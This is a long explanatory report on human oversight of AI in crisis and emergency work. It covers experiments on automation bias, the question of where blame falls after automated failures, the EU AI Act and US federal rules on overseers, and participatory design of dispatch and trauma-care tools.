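The most relevant experiments come from aviation research of the 1990s, and they offer little support for simply adding people. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students worked on simulated flights, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. They kept a marker on a moving target, reported when they passed points on a map, and reacted to gauges. An automated aid announced most events, but it missed six and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right, so they could have caught every error by looking at the screen.

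On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did not do detectably better than people working alone on either measure.

If one person follows a wrong instruction 54% of the time (3.25 ÷ 6), and a pair does so only when both members independently miss the problem, the pair should follow about 29% of wrong instructions (0.54 × 0.54), or fewer than two out of six. A difference that large would very probably have shown up with 48 crews in each group, so the second person was not providing anything close to an independent check.

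The way Skitka set up the pairs suggests a reason. Both members had the same vague duty to monitor, only one of them pressed the buttons, and the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. The experiment therefore did not test a checker who had a separate source of information and no other task. A parallel study at NASA's Ames Research Center found that the errors persisted among professional pilots flying in pairs, but it had no solo pilots to compare them with.

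Instructing people to check did not clearly help either. Some students learned in training that they must verify the aid's instructions, and some saw the word "Verify" beside each one, but neither measure had a reliable effect. Training that explained how people come to rely too much on such aids, and how to avoid it, did help. Students with that training followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. However, they still followed more than four in ten wrong instructions and missed as many unannounced events as the other students.

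Holding people accountable has produced mixed results. Wilkins, in an Arizona State University thesis, lists an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) among the studies in which accountability improved performance. But in *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, holding professional pilots accountable in a flight simulation made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors. However, the researchers found this link afterwards and had not created the feeling of accountability, so it may only mean that careful pilots also take their responsibility seriously. If so, making someone the source checker will not make them careful.

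An earlier experiment in Skitka's report points to the same gap between formal and felt responsibility. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility also tended to follow more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66 among 39 people. They answered the questions after the task, though, so some may have been describing how they had just behaved.

Later tests are scarce. Wilkins notes that most research on accountability concerns people dealing with other people, and doubts whether the early results apply to present-day automation. Whyte's experiments on cyber conflict suggest that visible roles could backfire if people relax once they believe a human has been involved. A clear role also doesn't guarantee attention. Drivers have a clear role, yet in a Volvo experiment described in The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, almost 30%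 of participants let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object.

None of these experiments compared crisis teams with and without settled roles, so the best case for the six roles is indirect. The roles give people separate evidence to examine, which the pairs in Skitka's experiment lacked, and reserve time to examine it. It is unknown whether that is enough to make the checks independent.

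### Judgement during the crisis or before it

Santoro, a professor of management, argues in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?* that people should set limits and settle trade-offs while they are designing the system, rather than rely on late checks. He considers human intervention at the last stage too slow and too inconsistent to be a safeguard in a crisis. The people who intervene also often share the biases and gaps in information that the system was supposed to overcome.

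One of Santoro's examples is a police dispatch system that sends too many patrols to minority neighbourhoods. Officers could override individual recommendations, but each override moves patrols away from somewhere else, and the model remains biased. Its designers could instead examine its training data, change how it measures risk, and decide openly how much efficiency to give up for fairness. In his other example, a system looks for a terrorist's white van. Officers recognise a suspicious van by its route, timing and the way it is driven. He argues that if those signs are systematic enough to guide an officer, designers can build them into the model, which will apply them more consistently than a frightened person would.

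One argument for human judgement at the moment of decision is that some events are unforeseen. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, notes that designers cannot program an automated system for every event, and that most accidents combine circumstances they did not anticipate. Kates and Martuscello, in *Keeping humans in the loop*, want emergency managers and AI to work together, with people keeping the tasks that call for a trusted human presence. They also want managers to remain able to do the work by hand. Many of the most capable systems need a network connection, which a hurricane may cut.

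Santoro's argument works for signs that recur and that people can describe in advance, such as the white van. It works less well when an officer notices something odd for the first time, or when an attacker has learned the rule and hires a red car instead.

His column offers no data. The experiments on haste and on crews support his premise that late checks miss many errors, but they do not show that early judgement does better. The classification of the Minab school was an early human judgement, and it stayed in the database long after it stopped being true. Late intervention can also work, as it did when officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship about as late as anyone could.

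The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. Santoro still expects managers to watch the results closely, so someone needs the time and authority to do that. Gaube and colleagues plan for both real-time and systemic oversight, and they accept that people may be unable to follow many interacting AI agents in real time. Such systems may need guardrails that people set before deployment.

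People still disagree about which questions to settle before a crisis and which to leave until it happens, but the levee example suggests an answer. How many needless evacuations a town will accept to avoid one flooded district is a question of values that does not depend on tonight's weather. The town can debate it in public a year ahead, whereas a mayor with five minutes is likely to answer it badly. But only someone there tonight can tell whether the gauge by the bridge is working. A threshold should therefore reflect the town's values and not rely on facts that may change. The hard cases are those in which the facts make the old values look wrong. If the only evacuation road now runs past a burning chemical plant, for instance, evacuating is far more dangerous than the town assumed when it chose 5%, and someone must have the authority to set the threshold aside.

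### Who takes the blame

The roles defined before a disaster will partly determine whom an inquiry holds responsible afterwards. In a highly automated system, the person nearest the failure may take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this, because the person protects the technology's reputation much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

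Her first case is the accident at Three Mile Island, where the operators misread the reactor for reasons outside their control. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level that mattered, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident. A presidential commission described these systemic problems but also wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people had not failed, and newspapers blamed human error.

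In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and control passed from the autopilot to the pilots. One of them raised the nose, which is the wrong response to a stall. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The stall warning stopped at the steepest angles and restarted whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. All 228 people on board died. The official report listed several causes, including training and the design of the system's feedback, but American news coverage focused on the pilots.

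Elish finds part of the explanation in how regulators certify an autopilot. The autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it does so and the plane still crashes, then under the rules only the pilot can have failed. American regulations also make the pilot directly responsible for operating the aircraft, even though software flies it for most of the journey, so the way a role is written can create the crumple zone.

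Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Its operators could not have known about the error, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the story became public. Elish suggests that crumple zones are more likely to form straight after a sudden, well-publicised accident. That fits the case of the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Two months later, a preliminary federal report said that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's factory-fitted automatic braking was switched off while it drove itself.

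Elish chose a few famous cases and studied mostly American public perceptions of them, so her work does not show how often operators take too much of the blame. She also accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, though people can be at fault and still receive far more than their share of the blame.

Suppose the county with the levee names a duty officer "responsible for AI oversight". The officer sees the forecast but not the gauge readings, has ten minutes to decide, and isn't allowed to contact the mayor. If the model misses a breach, the inquiry will find that the officer approved its output. Appointing the officer would not have made the county safer, and it would draw attention away from the people who bought the model.

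To avoid this, the county can hold each role-holder responsible only for what they could have known and could have changed. The source checker should answer for how they used the ten minutes, not for a fault that would have taken a day to find. The mayor answers for the order and for the default the town adopted. The system approver answers for allowing the model to run on a river where nobody had tested it, which is close to Santoro's demand that accountability follow the design decisions. The log makes it possible to draw these distinctions later because it records what each person could see at minute 15, before anyone knew the outcome.

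Dividing responsibility six ways creates a risk that contributors will blame one another and nobody will answer for the result. Elish discusses the problem using the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's phrase "the problem of many hands". This risk is a reason to keep a single decision owner for each order, even though others answer for their parts.

Sometimes a county will find that it can't give the duty officer the information or time to check the forecast. It could then admit that the forecast triggers the evacuation automatically, and hold the people who approved that arrangement responsible for it. Residents may find this less comforting than an officer's approval. But as The Straits Times column warns, an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than plainly having none. People who know that nobody will check the forecast also have a reason to test the model before a flood.

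## What do laws and official rules require of the human overseer?

From December 2027, European law will require organisations that use certain high-risk AI systems to assign oversight of those systems to trained people with real authority. American federal agencies already have a similar duty for the systems that most affect people's rights and safety. Both sets of rules cover the overseer's training and powers, but neither specifies how long a check must take or how many errors it must catch. Many of the tools that crisis leaders use fall outside both sets of rules.

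### What the AI Act asks of sellers and users

The EU's AI Act divides the duties between the provider, normally the company that develops a system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. In the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

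- understand what the system can and cannot do, well enough to notice when it misbehaves
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such output (automation bias)
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The clause on automation bias is weaker than it looks, because people can be aware of a bias and still not resist it. In Skitka's flight experiment, on-screen reminders to verify did not clearly help, but training about over-reliance reduced some errors. A provider might satisfy the clause with an on-screen warning, though training would probably help more.

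Training is mainly the deployer's job. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The article does not define "support", but if it includes a relief shift or a second person to check the work, it could matter a great deal in a crisis.

These duties cover much of what the Dagstuhl group thought an overseer needs. Understanding the system is part of epistemic access, and the power to override it is part of causal power. But the articles barely address self-control and fitting intentions, so an exhausted overseer who mainly wants to stay out of trouble could still have all the training and authority the law requires.

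### Which crisis tools are covered?

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Its entry on emergencies covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches responders or sets priorities among them, or triages emergency patients. EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* reproduces the entry for Europe's emergency call centres. In May 2026, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* added examples. The Commission's *Essential Services* page also lists tools that fall under the entry but are exempt from its duties because they perform only narrow or preparatory tasks.

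| High-risk | Under the entry but exempt | Outside the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks emergency calls by urgency | Shows a commander where casualties are and their body temperature, without ranking them | Transcribes calls and picks out keywords |
| Listens to a live call and helps the call-taker recognise a life-threatening emergency | Interprets weather data to help position fire crews in advance, with analysts and the commander confirming the result | Forecasts floods or fires without deciding where responders go |
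| Predicts how a wildfire will spread and recommends where to send crews | | Trains responders in simulated disasters |

The live-call assistant closely resembles the software that flagged cardiac arrests in Copenhagen. The examples are not binding, and Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described the guidelines as a draft in November.

The exemptions roughly cover tools that synthesize information rather than recommend actions, so the law requires the least oversight for the output that is hardest to check. The flood summary that left out the care home would be a hard case. Choosing which calls to include looks like classifying them, which would make the tool high-risk. But its maker could argue that it only presents existing facts in a structured way, as the commander's casualty map does. None of the emergency examples shows which reading is correct.

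The exemption for the weather tool has a different problem. It depends on analysts and a commander evaluating and confirming the output, but once the tool is exempt, Article 26 no longer obliges anyone to give them the training, authority or support that might make this check work. By contrast, the Commission still treats software that flags urgent calls in a queue as high-risk, even though a call-taker makes the decision.

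The levee forecast described earlier would probably fall outside the emergency entry unless the system also recommended where to send responders. The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have applied to a system like Maven or Lavender even if a European army had used it.

### Why the duties start in December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the uses in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Some emergency triage software is a medical device and may fall under the later date.

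One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards. A provider that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply. By October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had been published, so providers still have to work out for themselves what "effectively overseen" means.

The new dates will not move if the standards are late again (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Systems already in service by those dates fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must eventually comply even without such changes, but the original Act gave them until August 2030. A city that installs a system in 2027 may therefore have years before the duties apply to it.

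### A dispatch centre that ranks calls

In a hypothetical example of how the duties combine, a city's dispatch centre buys software that assigns an urgency level to each waiting call, and call-takers answer the most urgent first.

The provider has to show call-takers what the ranking can and can't do, including, for instance, whether it does badly with callers who whisper. Call-takers must also be able to move a call up the queue and to stop the ranking altogether. For many machines, the safe state after a stop is to do nothing, but here 40 people may be waiting on the line. Answering them in order of arrival could leave a caller with chest pain behind 39 others, so the provider and the centre need to agree on a better fallback in advance.

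The centre has a longer list of duties:

- **Staff.** It must choose and train the overseers and give them authority. It must also tell its workers about the system before using it.
- **Registration.** As a public authority, it may not use the system if the provider has not registered it in the EU database.
- **Faults.** If it has reason to think that the system poses a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority.
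- **Records.** It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them.
- **Callers.** It must inform the people about whom the system helps to make decisions. Article 26 makes no special arrangement for someone calling from a burning flat, so the centre would have to find a form of notice that doesn't delay the call.

Neither the provider nor the centre has to set a minimum review time, a maximum number of calls per person, or a share of errors that overseers must catch. The two articles specify how many people must check a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match. That rule has exceptions for policing and border control. Otherwise, deployers may organise their own resources as they choose.

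This matters most when the centre is busy. If call-takers share the work evenly, the time each has to check a ranking is

minutes per check = (60 × number of call-takers ÷ calls per hour) − minutes spent talking

If four call-takers handle 120 calls an hour, each has 2 minutes per call. Talking takes 1.5 minutes, which leaves 0.5 minutes to check the ranking. At 160 calls an hour, no time is left. The staff have the same training and authority in both cases, so the centre could meet the requirements for training and authority while nobody checks any rankings. A regulator could reply that this is not effective oversight, or that the staff lack "necessary support". That argument might well succeed, but it would have to rely on general wording rather than a specific number.

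A set review time could still become binding through the instructions for use. The provider may specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and the deployer must follow the instructions. If the instructions require a 30-second review of every call with the lowest ranking, the centre would apparently have to allow staff that time. Providers have little commercial reason to include such a requirement, because it makes their product more expensive to run, but a city could insist on it when it buys the software.

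### Assumptions that fail in the dispatch centre

The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) includes a chapter on flawed assumptions about oversight. The law firm Fox Rothschild lists them in its summary, *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Systems* (2025). Four are particularly relevant to the dispatch centre.

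Without safeguards, a system can exceed its intended function. For example, software designed for medical calls might keep ranking them during a chemical leak.

A related assumption is that the system will hand control to a person when something unusual happens. According to Fox Rothschild's summary of the paper, most systems cannot detect their own limits accurately enough to do this. After an earthquake, the software may therefore rank hundreds of unfamiliar calls with the same confidence as ordinary ones, and fail to hand over control when the centre most needs it to.

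The third mistake is to overlook how automation affects human judgement. A call-taker who sees "low urgency" before hearing the caller gets the system's assessment first, as did the people in the experiments who relied on such assessments too much when hurried.

Finally, a decision can be automated even when a human supervises the system, although people assume otherwise. In the dispatch centre, a person decides what to do about every answered call, but the software orders the queue. If it puts a call about a stroke last and the caller gives up after ten minutes, no person has made a decision about that call.

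In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) advises organisations to define and document oversight clearly, and to make it more formal and fail-safe as the risk rises. The EDPS does not supervise a city's dispatch centre, so its advice is not binding there.

### The American rules for civilian agencies

In the United States, the main federal rule is memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that directs how agencies are run. It dates from April 2025 (*Memo 25-21*, in the AI policy database AGORA). *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces it and an earlier Biden administration memo to the same decade of advocacy. Both memos require agencies to adopt minimum practices for managing risk.

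OMB calls AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. According to the legal publisher Mondaq, the practices required for such AI include testing the system before use, training and assessing the people who operate it or use its output, and ensuring human oversight in proportion to the risk. Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document that they had done this. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI.

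Under the memo, a system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency cannot leave the category just by adding someone to approve the output. That makes the memo a sounder starting point than the European exemption for the weather tool. But the phrase "principal basis" leaves another gap. If an official reads an AI summary and field reports and also takes a call from the governor, the agency could argue that the summary was only one input among several, not the principal basis for the decision.

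The memo binds only federal agencies, so a county dispatch centre could buy the same software as the European city without having to follow it. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices, as are pilot programmes of limited scale and duration that the agency's chief AI officer has certified. An agency that rushes a new tool into use during a hurricane might be able to classify it as a pilot.

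### Human judgement over the use of force

The central American text on weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The think tank CNAS (2023) noted that a revision that year kept the phrase, which has been central to the American position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

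The required level of judgement is whatever is "appropriate", which might mean a decision about each target or only the decision to switch a defensive system on. Many people nevertheless think a human must approve every shot. In 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that policy required a person in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the revision, says he was wrong. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepts that the directive's wording recognises the value of human judgement, but criticises the department for missing a chance to clear up its ambiguities.

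The directive probably does not cover decision support, since it expressly excludes systems that are not weapon systems. On a plain reading, a missile may fall under the directive while software such as Maven, which helps to choose its target, does not. Human judgement over the use of force is arguably worth little if a machine has already shaped the list of targets. That is a good reason to change the directive, but its current wording is hard to read as covering such software.

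Even if the directive did apply, it might not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, because a person who approves a target is exercising human judgement even when the record behind it is years out of date. The law of war also requires feasible checks on the target, which the United Nations mission found missing.

### Do oversight duties make bad systems acceptable?

In 2021 Ben Green, who studies technology policy, made the best-known objection to such rules. He argued that people are mostly unable to do the oversight that policies expect of them, so requiring it gives false reassurance and lets governments adopt flawed or controversial algorithms because a human will supposedly catch the errors. He argued that it also shifts responsibility from the officials who chose the system to the staff who operate it. He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show beforehand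 that the proposed oversight works.

Much of the experimental evidence supports his premise, and others share his worry. An expert quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, complained that too many people see oversight as a panacea.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the centre to give call-takers training and permission to override the ranking, so they can insist on both instead of asking for them as a favour. A regulator can also ask the centre for proof that it has provided them. Another IAPP article warns that deployers often point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough, but the law requires more than naming an overseer. It is less certain how much pressure a regulator can apply, since the Act lets each country decide how far it can fine public authorities.

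The reply works when an employer can supply what the overseer lacks. If the duty officer at the levee has no training and isn't allowed to contact the mayor, a legal right to both could fix that. But if nobody could judge the forecast in ten minutes, Green is right, and the duty only makes a named person responsible for an output that nobody has checked.

His demand for evidence in advance is also compatible with the AI Act, because if people must be able to oversee a system "effectively", there ought to be some proof that they can. However, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional compliance testing cannot easily deal with such a requirement. An inspector can check that a stop button works by pressing it, but there is no agreed test of whether a call-taker at the end of a night shift still notices a wrong ranking.

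## How do crisis workers take part in design, and does it improve their decisions?

Call-takers know things about their work that suppliers and inspectors don't, such as when they stop reading the small text on the screen during a busy shift. In participatory design, the people who will use a system or be affected by its decisions help to design it and have a real say in the result. This brings their knowledge into the system while its makers can still change it.

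Participatory design differs from consultation and user testing because it gives participants a say in design decisions. In a consultation, designers ask people what they want and then decide alone. In user testing, designers show people something nearly finished and watch where they go wrong. Suppose a county wants software that summarises emergency calls. In a consultation, call-takers might fill in a survey, and in a user test they might report that the text is too small. As participants in the design, they could insist that every summary list the calls it left out, or persuade the county to hire two more call-takers instead.

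Participatory design began in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s, where researchers worked with trade unions to give employees some influence over the computer systems their employers were introducing. Two related approaches focus less on power. In co-design, users and designers share the creative work, usually without a political aim. Value-sensitive design starts from what the people affected by a technology care about, such as safety or privacy.

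### How much of a say?

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Madaio and colleagues compared nine traditions of participation, from workplace design to participatory democracy, and derived a four-level scale from them. The levels might look like this for the county's call summaries.

| Level | What the call-takers do |
|---|---|
| **Consult** | Rank features that the supplier has proposed |
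| **Include** | Discuss the supplier's options with the designers and with one another |
| **Collaborate** | Draw up their own versions, from which the county chooses |
| **Own** | Decide how the project runs and what comes out of it |

They then used the scale to examine 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods. In every project, participants helped shape the user interface. Only eight projects let them shape the system's purpose, and only eight asked for their views on the model, such as the thresholds it uses. None let participants rule out AI.

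Critics call it "pseudo-participation" when people only choose among ready-made options. In a crisis agency, flood officers might pick the colours of an alert while the supplier sets the threshold that triggers it. The agency could still tell an inquiry that its officers helped to design the system, and the officers would then share the blame for a threshold they never discussed.

Some researchers whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed defended limited participation as better than nothing, and one admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours. Two hours of participation may well improve a screen's layout, but it can also do harm if managers then claim that staff supported decisions they had no part in. An agency could reduce that risk by stating before the first workshop which decisions are still open and which have already been made.

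People also support participation for two reasons, which call for different evidence. One is that it produces better systems, which experiments can test. The other is that people have a right to influence what affects them. For example, a family living behind a levee has a claim to help choose the evacuation threshold even if its involvement doesn't make forecasts more accurate.

### From watching the work to rehearsing it

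Projects vary, but the design of a crisis tool usually goes through six steps:

1. Designers observe the work where it happens, in the control room or at the fire station.
2. Together with the staff, they map the decisions, including who makes each one, with what information, and by when.
3. Staff and designers sketch possible tools together.
4. The designers build a prototype, which may be no more than paper.
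5. Staff rehearse with it on realistic cases, against the clock, with some wrong outputs among the right ones.
6. The designers revise the tool, and the group repeats whichever steps the rehearsal has called into question.

Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026), in *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, show what the first two steps can contribute. They observed specialists at a hub that dispatches critical care teams. They identified three key stages in the workflow and found that calls take complex routes between them, so software that assumed a simple sequence would probably suit the work poorly. They also asked whether the hub should consider an AI system at all, a question that was not open to participants in any of the 80 projects in the review.

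Most people picture the middle steps when they think of participation. These steps are also the easiest to do badly, because a sketch shows what people expect to need, which may differ from what they need under time pressure.

### A display for trauma teams

The most fully documented example is a display for teams that treat badly injured children. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (*To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, 2025) designed it with doctors at Children's National Hospital in Washington and then tested it with staff from six hospital systems. The display supports two urgent decisions: whether a child needs a blood transfusion and whether they need a neurosurgical intervention.

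They first surveyed 79 doctors at the hospital, and 19 answered. Seventeen wanted the system to recommend a treatment. Fifteen wanted the probability that the patient would receive that treatment, and 15 wanted to see the patient information behind the model's output. Only three asked for information about the model's performance, and only three asked how its makers had developed it.

The researchers then interviewed nine emergency doctors for half an hour each. In each interview, the doctor spent five minutes sketching a display, then commented on the researchers' mock-ups, which the team kept revising between interviews. The doctors wanted an uncluttered screen that highlighted abnormal findings and showed changes over time. They were less sure about advice from the system. One complained that a label such as "medium risk" didn't make clear whether the system was recommending the treatment.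 Others worried about the legal consequences of overruling a recommendation, especially if it stayed in the patient's record.

This work produced two displays. The first provided information synthesis, collecting the findings on screen as they came in. The second also gave a risk prediction and a recommendation for each of the two treatments.

In the experiment, 35 surgeons, physicians and other trained staff each judged 12 short cases online. The researchers chose cases from real records that were hard for a statistical model to predict. For each case, a voice recording of about a minute and a half gave the ambulance crew's report and then the examination findings. Participants had until 30 seconds after the recording ended to decide.

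Each person had no AI in three cases, information synthesis in three, and synthesis with recommendations in six. The researchers simulated the AI to control its errors. Of the 12 recommendations each participant could receive, nine (75%) were right. Participants knew that the system could make mistakes but not how often. The researchers excluded one person who had trouble with the videos, which left 34 people who made 24 decisions each, or 816 in total.

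| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Information synthesis against no AI** | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| **Information and recommendations against no AI** | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| **Information and recommendations against information alone** | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

With an odds ratio of 1.80, someone who is right half the time without AI would be right about 64% of the time with it (1.8 ÷ 2.8). The interval for that figure runs from 55% to 73%. Neither kind of display made people measurably slower.

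Information synthesis alone brought no significant gain, but participants made only 204 decisions with it, half as many as with recommendations, so a modest benefit would have been hard to detect. The experiment also did not establish that recommendations beat synthesis, because the interval for that comparison includes 1, which would mean no difference.

#### Advice that came too late

The recommendations appeared at the end of the recording, after all the findings had been given. In 134 of the 408 decisions with recommendations, or about a third, participants submitted their answer and moved on before the recommendation appeared. Across the whole experiment, they gave about half of their first answers after hearing the ambulance report and the first vital signs but before the examination results.

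A rehearsal can expose problems such as advice that arrives after a doctor has made up her mind. A sketch probably won't, because she can't notice the delay while drawing a screen at a desk. Giving the advice earlier isn't an obvious remedy. Mastrianni and colleagues point out that earlier advice has a better chance of changing a decision, but it rests on less information and is more likely to be wrong.

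Participants sometimes gave their first answer only after seeing the recommendation, which also makes it harder to tell what produced the improvement. About 56% of final answers were right without AI, compared with at least 64% with information and recommendations, a difference of about 33 right answers over 408 decisions. But participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one after seeing a recommendation only 16 times, and they switched the other way at least twice. In another 35 decisions they gave their first answer after the recommendation and got it right, though they would presumably have got many of those right anyway. So the recommendations probably account for only part of the gain, and the rest may come from the information on the display or from chance.

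The wrong recommendations did little visible harm. Participants saw them in 71 decisions and ended up with the wrong answer in 34. In 26 of those 34, they had already chosen that answer before the system recommended it, so most of the errors were not due to over-reliance. They switched to it after seeing the recommendation in only two. Most participants had formed a view before any advice appeared, which may have protected them from being swayed.

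*From 911 to Hospital* (2026), which deals with AI in emergency medical services, suggests one stricter option, in which the system only collects data during the most serious calls, including trauma, and makes active suggestions only in minor ones. The trauma experiment gives some reason to doubt this rule, since AI recommendations were associated with better decisions and no measurable delay. The rule may still suit an ambulance crew busy with hands-on care, whereas a trauma leader usually stands at the foot of the bed and can glance at a screen.

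#### Did the doctors' participation help?

The experiment does not show whether the doctors' part in the design improved decisions, because it compared AI displays with no AI. A display that engineers designed without doctors might have done just as well. To measure the effect of participation, researchers would have to build a second display around the same model without users' help and compare the two.

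There was also little participation to credit for any improvement. Nine doctors sketched for five minutes each, and the researchers describe this phase as user research. On the four-level scale, it is mostly consultation. However, clinicians on the research team wrote and checked the cases and helped decide what the displays should show, so the study also drew on their medical knowledge.

The experiment itself has other limits. Each participant decided alone, although trauma care is teamwork. The AI was simulated, so it could fail only in ways its designers had planned. Neurosurgical decisions counted as correct if they matched what had happened to the real patient, which may not have been the best choice. All six hospital systems have top-level trauma centres, so smaller hospitals with fewer specialists may get different results.

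### What people ask for and what they turn out to need

Only three of the 19 doctors in the survey wanted to know how well the model performed. In the experiment, several of the 12 participants who ignored the recommendations said they distrusted a system that might be wrong and whose training nobody had explained. A surgeon asked whose recommendations the AI was using and mentioned trusting colleagues because their training was familiar.

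These results do not establish that the doctors misjudged what they needed. The survey and the experiment were both anonymous, so nobody can tell whether any doctor changed their mind. The researchers had also deliberately withheld details of the model's development, which would make a careful person suspicious. The survey asked what information doctors would consider when the system advised them about a transfusion. A doctor may reasonably want accuracy statistics during earlier training but not on the screen while treating a bleeding child. Designers should therefore ask both what information people want and when they need it.

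The doctors' opinions of the displays also did not fully match their results. They ranked both displays as more effective than no AI, but the experiment found a clear benefit only for the one with recommendations. (The preference for synthesis was only just statistically significant.) They were suspicious mainly of the recommendations and had few worries about synthesis, which one junior surgeon described as "pretty objective".

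That is backwards if omissions are harder to catch than bad advice. Mastrianni and colleagues acknowledge that their displays left out potentially vital information that the team had not yet collected, and they suggest that showing the gaps might have made doctors more critical. The doctors had reasonably asked for a clean, concise screen, but listing missing findings makes a screen longer, so following their request too closely could have made omissions harder to notice.

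It is best to treat users' requests as predictions about what will help, and to test them in a rehearsal with planted errors. If staff prefer display A but catch more mistakes with display B, the agency can show them their results and ask again. It shouldn't simply impose B, because people may stop using a tool they dislike.

### Overseers who redid the machine's work

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave participants a much larger part in the design. They ran four workshops with three people each, all students or researchers in computer science or psychology with grading experience. The participants oversaw an AI system that graded student tests, discussed what had made the job hard, and in a second session built paper versions of the interface they wanted. None of them were crisis workers, and no lives were at stake. But unlike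 the trauma study, the workshops dealt with the overseer's job itself.

The groups had 20 minutes to check the grading of 82 answers, just under 15 seconds each. Most people started by regrading every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's. They later judged this inefficient, and several felt frustrated or useless. One participant had understood that the job was to oversee the AI, but went back to grading out of habit because the answers looked like the exams they had always graded.

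An experienced river forecaster asked to oversee a model could easily do the same and make her own forecast, because that is what she knows how to do. This would be an excellent independent check for a single levee, but with 30 recommendations an hour it would fail as completely as it did in the workshops. She would have to choose which recommendations to examine.

The participants asked for a clear idea of their role and responsibilities, insight into how the AI reached its results, meaningful work, and contact with other people. To meet these needs, all the groups added ways to sort or group the answers in their prototypes, for instance to find students who would fail because of a small error. One group separated finding errors from fixing them, so that nobody would end up grading again. Two groups removed the button for accepting or rejecting each answer and kept only a button for finishing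 the whole task.

Removing the accept button makes sense for grading exams, because it stops people from feeling that they must judge all 82 answers. It could be dangerous in an evacuation system if orders then go out unless someone objects. The overseer would have moved from approving each order (in the loop) to monitoring the system and intervening when needed (on the loop). The participants did not have to consider this, because a wrong grade can be corrected later. Anyone adapting the idea for a control room would have to decide which outputs can safely take effect without approval.

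Some of the other ideas would make the work more pleasant but not necessarily more effective. One group wanted to check the tests that were most fun, and another designed the AI as a penguin that danced when a good answer appeared. Faas and colleagues warn that human-like or animal-like features may encourage bias and over-reliance. They also argue that bored overseers lose the motivation to do the job properly, which is plausible for long shifts. Nobody has yet tested whether people catch more errors with any of these interfaces.

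### Agreements made before the fire

ASSISTANCE, a European research project with 19 partners in eight countries, aimed to develop tools to protect first responders in large disasters. As part of the project, *Designing Adjustable Work Agreements for Hybrid Intelligent Disaster Management* (Leijnse, 2021) applied value-sensitive design to a chemical accident. In this method, designers first list the people a technology will affect and what they value, then ask those people about it, and finally examine how particular features support or harm those values.

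In the scenario, a firefighter has to contain leaking barrels of ethanol and petrol close to a fire. The wind may turn and drive the fire towards them. An AI agent monitors the wind and the gas cloud and sends warnings to a tablet, so that the firefighter can concentrate on the barrels. Before the mission, the firefighter settles three "work agreements" with the system:

- whether its messages contain only information or also advice
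- whether the team leader receives the warnings too
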